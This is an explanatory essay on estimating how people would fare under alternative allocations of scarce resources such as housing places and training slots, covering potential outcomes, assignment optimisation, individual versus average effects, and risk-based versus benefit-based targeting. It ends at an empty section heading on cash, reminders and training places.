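# Predicting how different people would fare under alternative allocations of a scarce resource

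## What has to be known to choose between allocations

Predicting how people would fare under alternative allocations of a scarce resource means estimating each person's outcome under each option they might receive. Housing agencies face this task when they have more homeless households than places, as do transplant services with more patients than kidneys and employment offices with more job seekers than training places. People respond differently to the same help, so results depend on who gets what as well as on how much is available. But an agency carries out only one allocation and never sees what would have happened under the others.

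Two bodies of work that developed largely separately bear on this problem. Operations research, the mathematics of planning, has had practical methods since the 1950s for finding the best allocation once someone has assigned a number to every possible match of person and place. Statistics has developed, mainly since the 1970s, an account of what such numbers mean and when they can be estimated from data. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) combined the two in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, using records from the homeless services of a large American metropolitan area. They describe their study as one of the first of its kind for social services.

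### Allocations and rules

An allocation is a complete list of who receives what, within the available budget or capacity. Suppose a city has three households in need and one place each in an emergency shelter, rapid rehousing and transitional housing. Assigning household A to the shelter, B to rehousing and C to transitional housing is one of six possible allocations. In the American system, a shelter offers a bed at once, usually for a short stay. Rapid rehousing helps with the rent for up to 24 months. Transitional housing provides a place in shared premises, also for up to 24 months. It is the most intensive of the three because a caseworker helps with the household's other problems.

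An allocation rule is a procedure that turns what an agency knows about people into an allocation. Providers in the city that Kube and colleagues studied followed a simple rule, first come, first served. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2022) describes a more elaborate one that many American communities used for homeless young people. A questionnaire yields a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Those who score 8 or more qualify for permanent supportive housing (long-term help with rent plus intensive support), those who score 4 to 7 typically join the list for rapid rehousing, and those below 4 get basic services only. Rahmattalabi and colleagues criticize these cut-offs because nobody had tied them to an estimate of how each kind of housing affects the people in each band.

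An agency can compare two allocations for this week's three households without having an allocation rule in mind. To judge a rule, it also has to know how people who have not yet arrived would fare. Computer scientists usually call such a rule a "policy". Economists use the term "statistical treatment rule", which *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) describes as a function that uses sample data to choose a treatment allocation.

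### One outcome per person

The potential outcome Y_i(k) is the outcome that person i would have under option k, whether or not i receives it. Here, Y is 1 if a household returns to homelessness within two years and 0 if it does not. Household A then has three potential outcomes, Y_A(shelter), Y_A(rehousing) and Y_A(transitional), each equal to 0 or 1.

The individual effect is the difference between one person's potential outcomes under two options. For household A, the effect of transitional housing rather than shelter is Y_A(transitional) − Y_A(shelter). It equals −1 if transitional housing would prevent a return that a shelter stay would not, 0 if the outcome would be the same under both, and +1 if transitional housing would lead to a return that shelter would have prevented. Holland (1986) stresses in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of one cause is always relative to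 another, so "the effect of transitional housing" is undefined until the alternative is specified. The options also have to be things that could happen to the person. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, tie causality to an action applied to a unit, and in Holland's example a pupil's schooling can be a cause of a test score in this sense, while the pupil's race cannot.

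Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, and so nobody can observe the effect, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In his example, a fourth-grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and the test at the end of the year reveals only the outcome under the programme the child took. Holland contrasts this with a light switch, where flicking the switch seems to show both outcomes. Even that belief assumes that the light would otherwise have stayed as it was, and it loses its support if the light has been going on and off by itself all evening. An agency that houses families faces a problem much more like the fourth-grader's, because a year in a shelter changes a family, and the agency can no longer observe how that family would have fared if it had gone straight into rehousing.

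The records used in the study by Kube and colleagues cover 13,940 households and four services (the three above and homelessness prevention, a short-term payment for those about to lose a home). Of these households, 3,448 were ineligible for prevention. Counting only the services open to each household, the records contain 13,940 outcomes, one for the service each household received, and lack about 38,000 for the services they could have received instead.

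Holland offers two ways round. What he calls the scientific solution is to assume that some units are alike, or that one unit stays the same over time, as a laboratory does with well-understood equipment. The statistical solution gives up on the single unit and aims at an average over a population. Because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

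where 1 and 0 stand for two options and E for an average over the population. Some people can supply information about the first term and other people about the second. How each person came to receive one option or the other then becomes very important.

For an allocator, a single average over everybody is too coarse, since it is the same number for every household. The usual refinement is the conditional average effect,

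E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

which is the average individual effect among people who share the same recorded characteristics x: the same age, say, with the same income, family size and number of earlier calls to the homeless hotline. Forecasts of how a household would fare under each option are, in nearly all applied work, estimates of conditional averages of this sort, E[Y(k) | X = x].

### "Will" and "would"

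Predicting what will happen to a household under current practice is different from predicting what would happen to it if it got a particular option. Suppose that households of a certain kind return to homelessness 10% of the time after transitional housing and 50% of the time after a shelter stay, and that caseworkers have so far sent 80% of them to transitional housing. The records then show a return rate of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18. A model fitted to those records will forecast 18% for the next such household, and the forecast will be right as long as caseworkers go on as before. But it does not help them decide where to send the household, because 18% is not the risk in either place. The forecast will also be wrong if the transitional programme closes, because the true figure will then be 50%.

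In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write the "will" question as E[Y | X], the average outcome given whatever decisions people made in the past. They write the "would" question as E[Y(1) | X] or E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if people did or did not receive the resource. They find the "will" version more common in practice, even in systems meant to direct help. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) treats prediction and counterfactual prediction as separate tasks, with description as a third. Counterfactual prediction needs stronger assumptions than ordinary prediction, as *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) notes, and more data of the same kind do not remove the need for them.

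### The assignment problem

Suppose now that somebody has supplied the forecasts. Let v_ik be the predicted outcome for person i under option k, on a scale where more is better; for the households, v_ik is the probability of not returning to homelessness. Let x_ik be 1 if person i gets option k and 0 otherwise, and let C_k be the number of places in option k. The agency then wants to

maximise Σ_i Σ_k v_ik x_ik,

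subject to Σ_k x_ik = 1 for every person and Σ_i x_ik ≤ C_k for every option.

Each person gets exactly one option, and no option can take more people than it has places. If some people must go without, "nothing" counts as an option with unlimited places. This is a version of the assignment problem, which in its classic form matches n people to n jobs.

Trying every allocation would find the best one, but there are often too many to try. Schrijver's *On the history of combinatorial optimization (till 1960)* recounts that around 1950 the psychologist Robert Thorndike took the problem to a mathematician, who told him there was no problem because the number of permutations was finite. Thorndike called this "rather cold comfort", since ten men and ten jobs already allow more than three and a half million. Harold Kuhn soon developed a faster method and in 1953 used it to solve several 12-by-12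 cases by hand, each in under two hours. In 1957 James Munkres showed that the work grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of people to be assigned. Kube and colleagues, using modern software, found each optimal allocation in 0.03 seconds on average.

The computing is therefore the easy part, and has been for seventy years. Kuhn's *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem*, which introduced the method, opens with the words "Assuming that numerical scores are available". A housing agency doesn't have such scores, because each score is a claim about a potential outcome, and at most one potential outcome is ever observed for each person.

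### Three households, three places

Let the forecast probabilities of returning to homelessness be these:

| Household | Shelter | Rehousing | Transitional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With one place of each kind, there are six possible allocations. The expected number of returns under each is the sum of its three probabilities. The best allocation has the smallest sum, and it also has the largest total of v_ik.

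| A | B | C | Expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehousing | Transitional | Shelter | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Transitional | Rehousing | Shelter | 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.90 |
| Shelter | Transitional | Rehousing | 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.95 |
| Rehousing | Shelter | Transitional | 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.00 |
| Transitional | Shelter | Rehousing | 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 1.00 |
| Shelter | Rehousing | Transitional | 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 1.15 |

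All three households would do best in transitional housing, so "give each household what works best for it" does not determine an allocation. The best allocation puts B in transitional housing, A in rehousing and C in the shelter, for 0.70 expected returns. A natural alternative, giving more intensive help to households at higher risk in the shelter, swaps A and B and raises expected returns to 0.90. It does worse because having transitional housing instead of rehousing lowers B's risk from 0.35 to 0.10 but A's only from 0.30 to 0.25.

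As long as everyone gets a place and all returns count equally, the agency needs to know the differences within each row, which are the effects, but not the general level of a household's risk. If every one of A's figures were 0.20 higher, every total would rise by 0.20 and the ranking would stay the same. Knowing only the average effects would not help the agency choose. The average return probabilities are about 0.47 in the shelter, 0.30 in rehousing and 0.18 in transitional housing, so an agency that knew only those averages would expect 0.95 returns from each of the six allocations. The averages are a good argument for building more transitional housing, but the agency could not use them to decide who should live in it.

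The planner also can't decide for each household separately, because whether B should have the transitional place depends on A's figures as much as on B's. *Optimal treatment assignment rules under capacity constraints* (Sunada and Izumi, 2025) identifies this need to coordinate choices across the whole range of people as the reason capacity limits are hard for the theory of allocation rules.

An error in just one of the nine numbers can change which allocation is best. If B's true probability of returning after transitional housing were 0.30 instead of 0.10, the allocation that looked best would yield 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.90, the same as the ranking by risk. If it were 0.40, that allocation would be worse than the ranking by risk. But the figure for C in transitional housing could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the best choice.

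### A real table of the same kind

Kube and colleagues built such a table for 13,940 households. They fitted Bayesian additive regression trees, a statistical model that adds up many small decision trees, to 35 recorded features of each household. With this model, they estimated each household's probability of returning under every service open to it. They then solved the assignment problem week by week for the 10,043 households that entered the system over 166 weeks, giving each service as many places as the number of households that actually entered it that week.

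The model predicts 2,855 returns under the caseworkers' placements and 2,611 under the optimal allocations, a reduction of 244, or about 8.5%. (The paper gives the reduction as 5.57% because it compares 2,611 with the 2,765 returns that actually occurred. Comparing one prediction with another seems fairer.) It is somewhat reassuring that 2,855 is close to 2,765, but this checks only the total of the table's entries for placements that took place. The predicted gain depends on the entries for placements that never happened, which this comparison can't check. The gap of 90 households between predicted and actual returns is also more than a third of the size of the predicted gain.

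Another reason for caution about the size of the gain is that a 2019 version of the work predicted one nearly five times as large. In *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler used a smaller sample from the same city's records and predicted that optimal allocation would cut the return rate from 43.72% to 31.88%, a fall of almost 12 percentage points. The predicted fall in the 2023 version is from 28.43% to 26.00%, less than two and a half points. The two results don't contradict each other, because the samples differ, but they came from the same team using the same general method. Neither allocation was ever carried out, so neither forecast can be checked against outcomes.

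Other papers have reused the table's estimates. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) uses them for the same three services as the example, scoring each match as one minus the probability of return, and *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) uses them for all 13,940 households. Such work needs some set of numbers to test its methods on, and using these is reasonable. But they are estimates of outcomes nobody observed, so conclusions about which real groups would gain or lose are only as reliable as the estimates.

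### What the numbers take for granted

Anyone who reads the best allocation off a table like this assumes at least three things about every entry in it.

The entry has to be causal. The 0.10 for B in transitional housing must be the return rate that households like B would have if the agency placed them there. The return rate among households actually placed there may be lower, because caseworkers may have picked those with the best prospects (confounding). If caseworkers never placed a household like B there (a lack of overlap), the figure is an extrapolation.

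The effect of each resource on the people who receive it has to be stable. A place in transitional housing must offer the same length of stay and the same support next year as it did in the records, and households must respond to it as they did before. Rahmattalabi and colleagues state part of this as a formal condition, that there is only one version of each kind of housing. This condition may not hold, because shelters of the same kind can differ.

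Each person's outcome under an option also has to be independent of what the others get. The table has one number for A in rehousing, whoever gets the transitional place. If A's chances in rehousing depended on how many other tenants were looking for flats in the same month (interference), A would need a separate number for each allocation. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* (2026) addresses such problems with rules that use people's connections as well as their characteristics.

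### Whose outcomes count for how much

Even with a perfect table, the agency would have to decide how bad a return by each household would be. Adding up the probabilities treats all returns as equally bad. If the agency thought a return by household A was more than five times as bad as a return by B or C, perhaps because A has a newborn, it should put A in transitional housing and B in rehousing, even though the forecasts would be the same. According to the forecasts, this would add 0.20 expected returns, and the agency would have to judge whether protecting A justifies that increase.

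Planners are usually assumed to maximise the average outcome, but the literature acknowledges other aims. *Stochastic Treatment Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating* (2022) follows this convention and notes that a planner could instead use a criterion averse to inequality, such as one in which a person's weight depends on rank. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an allocation problem as a population, a capacity limit and a utility function that scores each combination of an outcome and a decision. The planner's aims enter through the utility function and the choice of outcome. One of the paper's examples gives credit only for reaching people whose outcome is beyond a cut-off, such as job seekers headed for long-term unemployment.

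Agencies rarely write down an objective function. Liu and colleagues cite a study of housing vouchers whose priority categories mixed health needs, local ties and ideas about who deserves help, and they argue that such aims should be made explicit and deliberated openly. An optimiser at least requires somebody to choose an objective before it can run.

Many people think a new system should not make anyone much worse off, but a plain sum does not account for this. In the optimal allocations of Kube and colleagues, 35% of households moved to a service with a lower predicted risk than the one they had actually received, 44% kept the same service, and 21% moved to one with a higher predicted risk. Adding a condition that no household's predicted risk could rise by more than five percentage points increased expected returns only from 2,611 to 2,644.

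How much the guarantee raises expected returns depends on the case. Suppose the three-household city starts with A in the shelter, B in rehousing and C in transitional housing, the worst of the six allocations, and then adopts the same five-point guarantee. It can no longer move C to the shelter, so the lowest expected number of returns it can reach is 0.95 instead of 0.70. The guarantee also measures harm against the old allocation, so it protects whoever happened to do well under it. In the city that Kube and colleagues studied, providers served people in order of arrival, so those people could have done well mostly because of the day they asked for help.

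## Whether a forecast can be about one individual

Each figure in Kube and colleagues' table estimates an average over similar households, and better data would not change that. Suppose an employment office runs a perfect experiment, in which it draws lots among thousands of job seekers for places on a training course and everyone complies with the result. A year later, 60% of those who drew a place have a job, compared with 40% of those who did not. Only chance determined who was in each group, so the difference of 20 percentage points is the average effect of the course. The office can repeat the comparison among women over 50 without qualifications to estimate a conditional average effect for them. It cannot measure the effect on one particular woman, because she was in only one of the two groups.

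### The choice of characteristics

She also belongs to many groups at once. Suppose half of the job seekers are parents and half have been out of work for more than a year. The course raises the employment rate by 30 points among parents and by 10 among everyone else. The course also raises the rate by 10 points among the long-term unemployed and by 30 among everyone else. For a parent who has been out of work for two years, the office could quote either 30 or 10, but it still wouldn't know the effect among long-term unemployed parents. If the four combinations are equally common, that effect could be 20 points or zero without changing any of these four averages.

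Each of these numbers is the true average effect in a group she belongs to. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know his risk of dying within 12 months. The insurer can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex with his smoking and drinking habits. Dawid calls this an "individualized" risk, to distinguish it from a truly individual one, and it changes depending on which habits are included. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that in medicine, too, valid prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) extends the problem from risks to effects.

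Dawid sees no good reason to expect the forecast for Sam to stop changing as more characteristics are added. The group that matches Sam also shrinks until only Sam is left. Twenty yes-or-no questions define more than a million groups, many times the number of households in the housing records.

Dawid makes more progress by starting with forecasts for individuals and checking them against groups. A forecaster passes his test if the average forecast matches the actual frequency in every subset of people that one can pick out using the recorded information. He shows that two forecasters who use the same information and both pass must, in the long run, give nearly the same forecast for each person. So there is an essentially correct forecast for a household given what the agency records, which is probably as individual as a forecast of this kind can get. If the agency records more, the correct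 forecast is different.

### Two worlds behind one experiment

Even if everyone agreed on the characteristics, an average effect of 20 points could come about in very different ways. A course can cost someone a job, for example by keeping them in a classroom when a good vacancy comes up. Here are two worlds that would both produce the office's results:

| Type of person | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
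| Has a job only with the course (helped) | 20% | 60% |
| Has a job only without the course (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Has a job either way | 40% | 0% |
| Has no job either way | 40% | 0% |

In both worlds, 60% of people would have a job if they took the course, and 40% would if they didn't. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) uses the same two rates and gives a case in between, where the course helps 50% of people and harms 30%.

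The two rates do put limits on the share harmed. Call this share h. Everyone who would have a job without the course either loses it because of the course or has one either way, so those with a job either way make up 0.4 − h. Everyone who would have a job with the course either has one anyway or owes it to the course, so the share helped is 0.6 − (0.4 − h) = 0.2 + h. That leaves 0.4 − h for those with no job either way. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.4, and the share helped lies between 0.2 and 0.6. In general, if p is the success rate with help and q the rate without it,

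max(0, q − p) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

Running the experiment on a million people would give more precise estimates of p and q but would not narrow this range. Recording more characteristics of each person can narrow it. Suppose the success rates are 90% with the course and 50% without it in one half of the job seekers, and 30% with or without it in the other half. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%, but the course can harm at most 10% of the first half and 30% of the second, which is 20% of everyone. The range shrinks to a single value only if, in each group, the outcome under at least one option is certain, which Dawid and Senn (2023) call "a most unusual state of affairs" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*.

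### Whether the difference should affect decisions

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, assume that each person would respond to a treatment in a definite way. Treating someone who would recover anyway is wasteful, and treating someone who would recover only if left untreated is harmful. They therefore argue that the decision should depend on the person's probability of benefit and probability of harm, and that the average effect is only the difference between the two. They add that data from outside the experiment can help narrow down both probabilities.

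Mueller and Pearl begin with a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If the drug also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl expect patients to feel very differently about these two cases. But in both cases, a patient's chance of dying is 10% whether or not she takes the drug. If she can't tell which kind of patient she is, it's hard to see why she should accept the pain relief in one case and refuse it in the other.

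Their main example is harder to dismiss. In an imaginary trial, 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% without it, and the rates are the same for men and women. A later survey finds that 70% of men choose to take the drug, and that 70% of the choosers and 70% of the avoiders survive. The surviving avoiders make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. The trial showed that only 21% of men would survive untreated, so none of the choosers would have survived without the drug. Similarly, the surviving choosers make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men, which is everyone who would survive on the drug, so it would have saved none of the avoiders. The drug would therefore save 49% of men and kill 21%. The survey figures for women are different, and the same reasoning shows that the drug would save 28% of them and kill none.

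Mueller and Pearl chose these numbers so that the ranges would narrow to single values. Their reasoning also assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people, which Dawid and Senn consider very unlikely. They cite TARGET, an arthritis study made up of two trials with nearly identical protocols. Patients on the same drug still had different outcomes in the two trials.

Dawid and Senn's main objection, though, is that none of this is needed. Let p_i and q_i be person i's chances of success with and without help, given what is known about them. If the people in a set S get the help, the expected number of successes is

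Σ q_i (over everyone) + Σ (p_i − q_i) (over those in S).

When places are limited, the best S therefore consists of the people with the largest conditional average effects. No other rule based on the same information produces more successes. Dawid and Senn consider a rule of treating a man in the example only if benefit is more than three times as likely as harm. His probability of benefit is 49% and of harm 21%, so he would go untreated. Applying the rule to all men would reduce survival from 49% to 21%.

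Letting each man decide would do much better than either policy, with 70% surviving. The drug raises survival from 0 to 70% among men who want it and lowers it from 70% to 0 among men who don't. These are ordinary conditional average effects, with the man's preference as the recorded characteristic. So the survey contains valuable information, but a doctor can use it without estimating a probability of harm.

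### Which objectives need the missing information

Dawid and Senn's result depends on the objective being a sum of people's outcomes. Under any allocation, each person has one outcome, from the option they get. The expected total therefore adds up one success rate per person, and it doesn't depend on how a person's outcomes under two options are related. For example, a hundred training places lead to 60 jobs in both World 1 and World 2. The same holds if places cost money, or if the office gives more weight to a job for a parent.

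It stops holding when the objective also depends on what would have happened to the person otherwise. Ang Li and Pearl, in their work on "unit selection" (choosing which people to treat), worked out a condition for when it doesn't matter, which they called gain equality. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain it for outcomes that are either good or bad. Let g be the gain from giving help to a person of each type. The two success rates are enough to make the decision if

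g(helped) + g(harmed) = g(succeeds either way) + g(fails either way).

Counting successes gives 1 − 1 = 0 + 0, which satisfies the condition. Including a cost per place subtracts the same amount from both sides, so the condition still holds. An office that regards causing a job loss as twice as bad as failing to prevent one gets 1 − 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so it needs to know which world it is in. An office that wants credit for every job it caused but ignores the job losses it caused also needs to know, because it gets 1 + 0 on the left and 0 on the right.

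*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, puts the two sides of the dispute into one formula. If a harm counts 1 + λ times as much as a benefit, the rule is to treat when

share harmed < average effect / λ.

Setting λ = 0 gives Dawid and Senn's rule: treat whenever the average effect is positive. With λ = 1, the limit for the training course is 20%, so the office should run it in World 1 but not in World 2. Most of the disagreement is therefore about values. Giving extra weight to harm is coherent, but it leads to fewer successes, as the men's example shows.

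Giving harms more weight than failures to help also requires deciding what counts as doing nothing. Sarvet and Stensrud note that the extra weight treats giving the treatment as an act and withholding it as an omission. This is fairly natural for a drug, but an agency that divides households among a shelter, rehousing and transitional housing has no neutral option. For example, a household might return to homelessness after rehousing but not after a shelter stay. Rehousing it would then count as a harm if the shelter is the default, but only as a failure to help if rehousing is the default.

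Sarvet and Stensrud also doubt the interpretation of "first, do no harm" behind the rule with extra weight. Doctors may use either of two treatments with equally good average results, even though some patients would have done better on the other one. Sarvet and Stensrud propose calling a treatment harmful if it worsens the expected outcome of patients with the same relevant features, which an experiment can establish. The five-point guarantee in the housing study was of this kind, because it concerned predicted risks. Guaranteeing that no household would actually end up worse off would require knowing the effect on each household.

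In their reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud report that the two ways of determining harm always agree. In the example, the data prove that the drug would kill some men and also show that its average effect is negative among the men who avoid it.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defend part of the Mueller and Pearl programme by observing that a decision-maker who puts extra weight on harm needs to know only whether the share harmed is below the limit. With survival rates of 49% and 21% and λ = 2, the limit is 14%. Dawid and Senn had used an example with these rates to show that the data do not determine the share harmed, which could be anything from 0 to 12%. That whole range is below the limit, so treatment is justified.

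### What sharper claims cost

Any further narrowing has to come from an assumption about how a person's outcomes under the two options are related. For the training course, some common assumptions have these consequences:

| Assumption added to the experiment | Share harmed | Share helped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–40% | 20–60% |
| The course never lowers anyone's chance of a job | 0–20% | 20–40% |
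| People who would find work without the course are at least as likely as others to find it with the course | 0–16% | 20–36% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 16% | 36% |
| The course never costs anyone a job | 0% | 20% |

The assumption that the course never stops anyone from getting a job gives the most precise answer, but it presupposes what the office wanted to find out. Wu and Wang report that a positive relation between the two outcomes is often a reasonable assumption in practice. Watson and Beckers assume that help never lowers anyone's chances. Under that assumption, the share harmed still reaches 20% if the course guarantees a job to a fifth of people and makes no difference to the other 80%, who have a 50% chance either way. If luck is independent in the two cases, a quarter of that 80% would have found a job without the course but not with it. It seems odd to say that the course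 harmed them, since it did not change their chances. Watson and Beckers accept that their measure counts such bad luck as harm, and suggest that a decision-maker could use a lower λ to allow for it. The problem also casts doubt on the premise that each person has one definite response.

For outcomes such as earnings, the usual assumption is rank preservation, meaning that a person would hold the same place in the ranking under both options. Suppose five people without the course earn 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 thousand dollars, and five similar people with the course earn 13, 15, 18, 24 and 30. The average effect is 2 thousand dollars. Under rank preservation, the person who earned 14 would have earned 15 with the course, and nobody loses. If the course reversed the ranking, the same person would have earned 24, and the one who earned 26 would have earned 13. Both assumptions fit the earnings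 data equally well. Wu and Wang point out that the method also needs the person's outcome under one of the options. An applicant still waiting for a decision doesn't have one.

Structural causal models replace the assumption about ranks with equations. Suppose a person's earnings are the sum of 2 if they take the course, a known amount for schooling, and a personal factor U. If someone without the course earned 14 and schooling accounts for 10, then U is 4, and with the course they would have earned 16. The method is to work out U from what happened, change the option, and recompute the outcome. It depends on having the right equation and enough observations to determine U. Chang (2025), in *Individual Causal Inference with Structural Causal Model*, considers a model with 50 hidden factors and two observed variables, where infinitely many combinations of hidden values fit the same person.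 One can assign probabilities to these combinations, but Chang concedes that the result still describes a population, adjusted to the known facts about the person.

Conformal inference assumes much less. It produces an interval that contains the individual effect for, say, at least 90% of people, if there is no unmeasured confounding and there is enough overlap. But the intervals are often wide, as Wu and Wang say, and with a yes-or-no outcome they can be useless. In World 1, 20% of people have an effect of +1 and the rest have 0, while in World 2, 40% have −1. A single interval that covers 90% of people must therefore include +1 in World 1 and −1 in World 2. An office that can't tell the worlds apart and gives everyone the same interval has to give −1 to +1, which covers every possible effect.

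### Digital twins and pretrained predictors

Some recent work uses simulation or large pretrained models to predict what would have happened to a particular person. A digital twin is a computer model of one person that can be run under both options. In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) proposes a series of tests for such models and describes the tests' limits. An evaluator can compare the twins' outcomes with real outcomes under each option, both overall and within subgroups, but no test can check how one person's two outcomes are related.

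Laudy illustrates this with two simulators that both predict an average outcome of 6 with treatment and 5 without it, with the same spread. In one, people who do well with treatment also tend to do well without it, and 87% of people benefit. In the other, people who do well with treatment tend to do badly without it, and only 61% benefit. Both would pass every comparison with real data. If a language model plays the person and generates the two outcomes in separate runs, the outcomes will be unrelated for any given description of the person, because of how the software works. Developers can impose a different relation, for instance by asking for both outcomes in one prompt, but Laudy stresses that imposing a relation is not evidence that it is correct. According to Laudy, nobody has yet put a simulator based on a language model through the full set of tests for a specific causal question.

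Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) on many artificial causal problems with known answers. Given a new dataset, one individual's full record and an alternative treatment, it predicts what that individual's outcome would have been. It had lower error than seven other methods on six of seven datasets from a synthetic benchmark. On a simulated factory line, it was right 98% to 100% of the time about whether a part would have passed inspection under a different pressing force. It also did best at predicting grape quality under a different harvest time, with an average error of 2% for sugar content, though the grape data were samples from a statistical model fitted to vineyard experiments. These are strong results, but in all three tests the researchers could check the predictions because a computer had generated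 the counterfactual outcomes, which nobody could do for real job seekers.

CAFE's training also makes the strong assumption that every relevant variable is observed and that each individual's unexplained part is added to the explained part. Under this assumption, if all the recorded characteristics date from before the decision, the decision has exactly the same effect on people with the same characteristics. The individual effect then equals the conditional average effect by assumption, and a case like World 2 can't arise.

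Han and colleagues do account for another kind of uncertainty, about which causal model is correct. They built six causal models that produce identical data but give different predictions for individuals. A one-unit change in the treatment leaves the outcome unchanged in three models, shifts it by half a unit in two, and shifts it by a third of a unit in one. CAFE's forecasts came close to the correct mixture of these effects, which is better than confidently picking one. But the weights in the mixture came from treating all six models as equally likely in advance, and more data of the same kind would not change them.

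Like rank preservation, CAFE uses the outcome a person has already had. If its assumptions held, it could help an agency review a past placement. A household applying for a place has no outcome yet, so the agency cannot infer the household's unexplained part and has only an average over similar households.

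## Helping those at most risk or those who would gain most

An agency that has only averages over similar people must still decide which average to rank applicants by. It could use baseline risk, the probability of a bad outcome without the resource, or benefit, the improvement the resource causes. Suppose Ruth and Omar both apply for the last place on a support programme. Among people like Ruth, a place lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 0.90 to 0.85. Among people like Omar, it lowers the risk from 0.50 to 0.20. The agency would choose Ruth if it ranked by risk and Omar if it ranked by benefit. Over a hundred such choices, always choosing Ruth would prevent 5 bad outcomes and always choosing Omar would prevent 30.

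With Y equal to 1 for a bad outcome, baseline risk is E[Y(0) | X = x] and benefit is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x]. Benefit cannot exceed baseline risk, because a risk cannot fall below zero. Someone with a baseline risk of 0.03 can gain at most 3 percentage points, so ranking by risk at least keeps places away from people who hardly need them. At higher baseline risks, this limit is of little use for predicting benefit. For example, Ruth could in principle gain 90 points but gains 5.

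### Why agencies rank by risk

Ranking by risk is common. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, mention humanitarian aid, homeless services and early-warning systems in schools. The case for it draws on three premises:

1. Agencies can predict risk from the records they already keep.
2. The people at most risk are also the ones who gain most.
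3. The worst-off have a claim to help even if others would gain more.

An agency needs the first premise and at least one of the other two.

Baseline risk is generally easier to predict than a programme's effects. Records from before the programme began show how people fared without it, so researchers don't need to run an experiment. (Records from a running programme show how people fare with it in place.) Liu and colleagues agree that effects are much harder to estimate. But predictions of risk may still be poor. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, predicted which Swiss job seekers would become long-term unemployed and were right about 65% of the time. Predicting that nobody would do so would have been right nearly 60% of the time.

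### Five trials

Sharma and Wilder tested the second premise on data from five randomised trials:

| Trial | Help | Outcome | People or households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-poor households, India | Large one-off capital grant | Household spending | 796 |
| National Supported Work, US | Job training | Income in 1978 | 722 |
| STAR, Tennessee | Class of 13–17 pupils instead of 22–25 | Kindergarten test scores | 3,712 |
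| Surgery patients | Licorice gargle | Throat pain after four hours | 236 |
| Headache patients | Acupuncture | Headache severity after a year | 401 |

Baseline risk was each person's predicted outcome without the help, from a model fitted to the people who had not received it. "High risk" here means a poor predicted outcome, such as a low income or a low test score.

For the effects, they used what statisticians call a doubly robust method. It starts from a model's predictions of a person's outcome under both options and then corrects the prediction for the option the person actually received. If m_k is the predicted outcome under option k and p_k the probability of receiving k, the corrected figure is

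m_k + (Y − m_k) / p_k.

Suppose the model predicts that a pupil would score 500 in a small class and 490 in a regular one. A fair draw puts her in a small class, and she scores 520. The prediction was 20 too low, and dividing by her one-half chance of a small class doubles the correction to 40. Her corrected small-class score is therefore 540, and her estimated effect is 540 − 490 = 50. A classmate with the same predictions scores 480, so his estimated effect is 460 − 490 = −30. Either figure alone is nearly useless, because it mostly reflects how well the pupil happened to do. But these errors cancel out over many pupils, and because the draw was random, the average estimate is close to the true average effect even if the model's predictions are poor.

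Sharma and Wilder then averaged these figures among people with similar baseline risk. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more, but in the job-training trial the gain barely changed with risk. The margins of error were wide throughout, and very little of the upward trend was statistically significant. Ranking by risk also tended to do better than choosing at random, but not clearly in any trial. These results weakly support the second premise. The estimated effects also varied a great deal among people at the same risk. Part of that variation is the same kind of luck that separated the two pupils, so the true effects probably vary less.

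### Cash, reminders and training places

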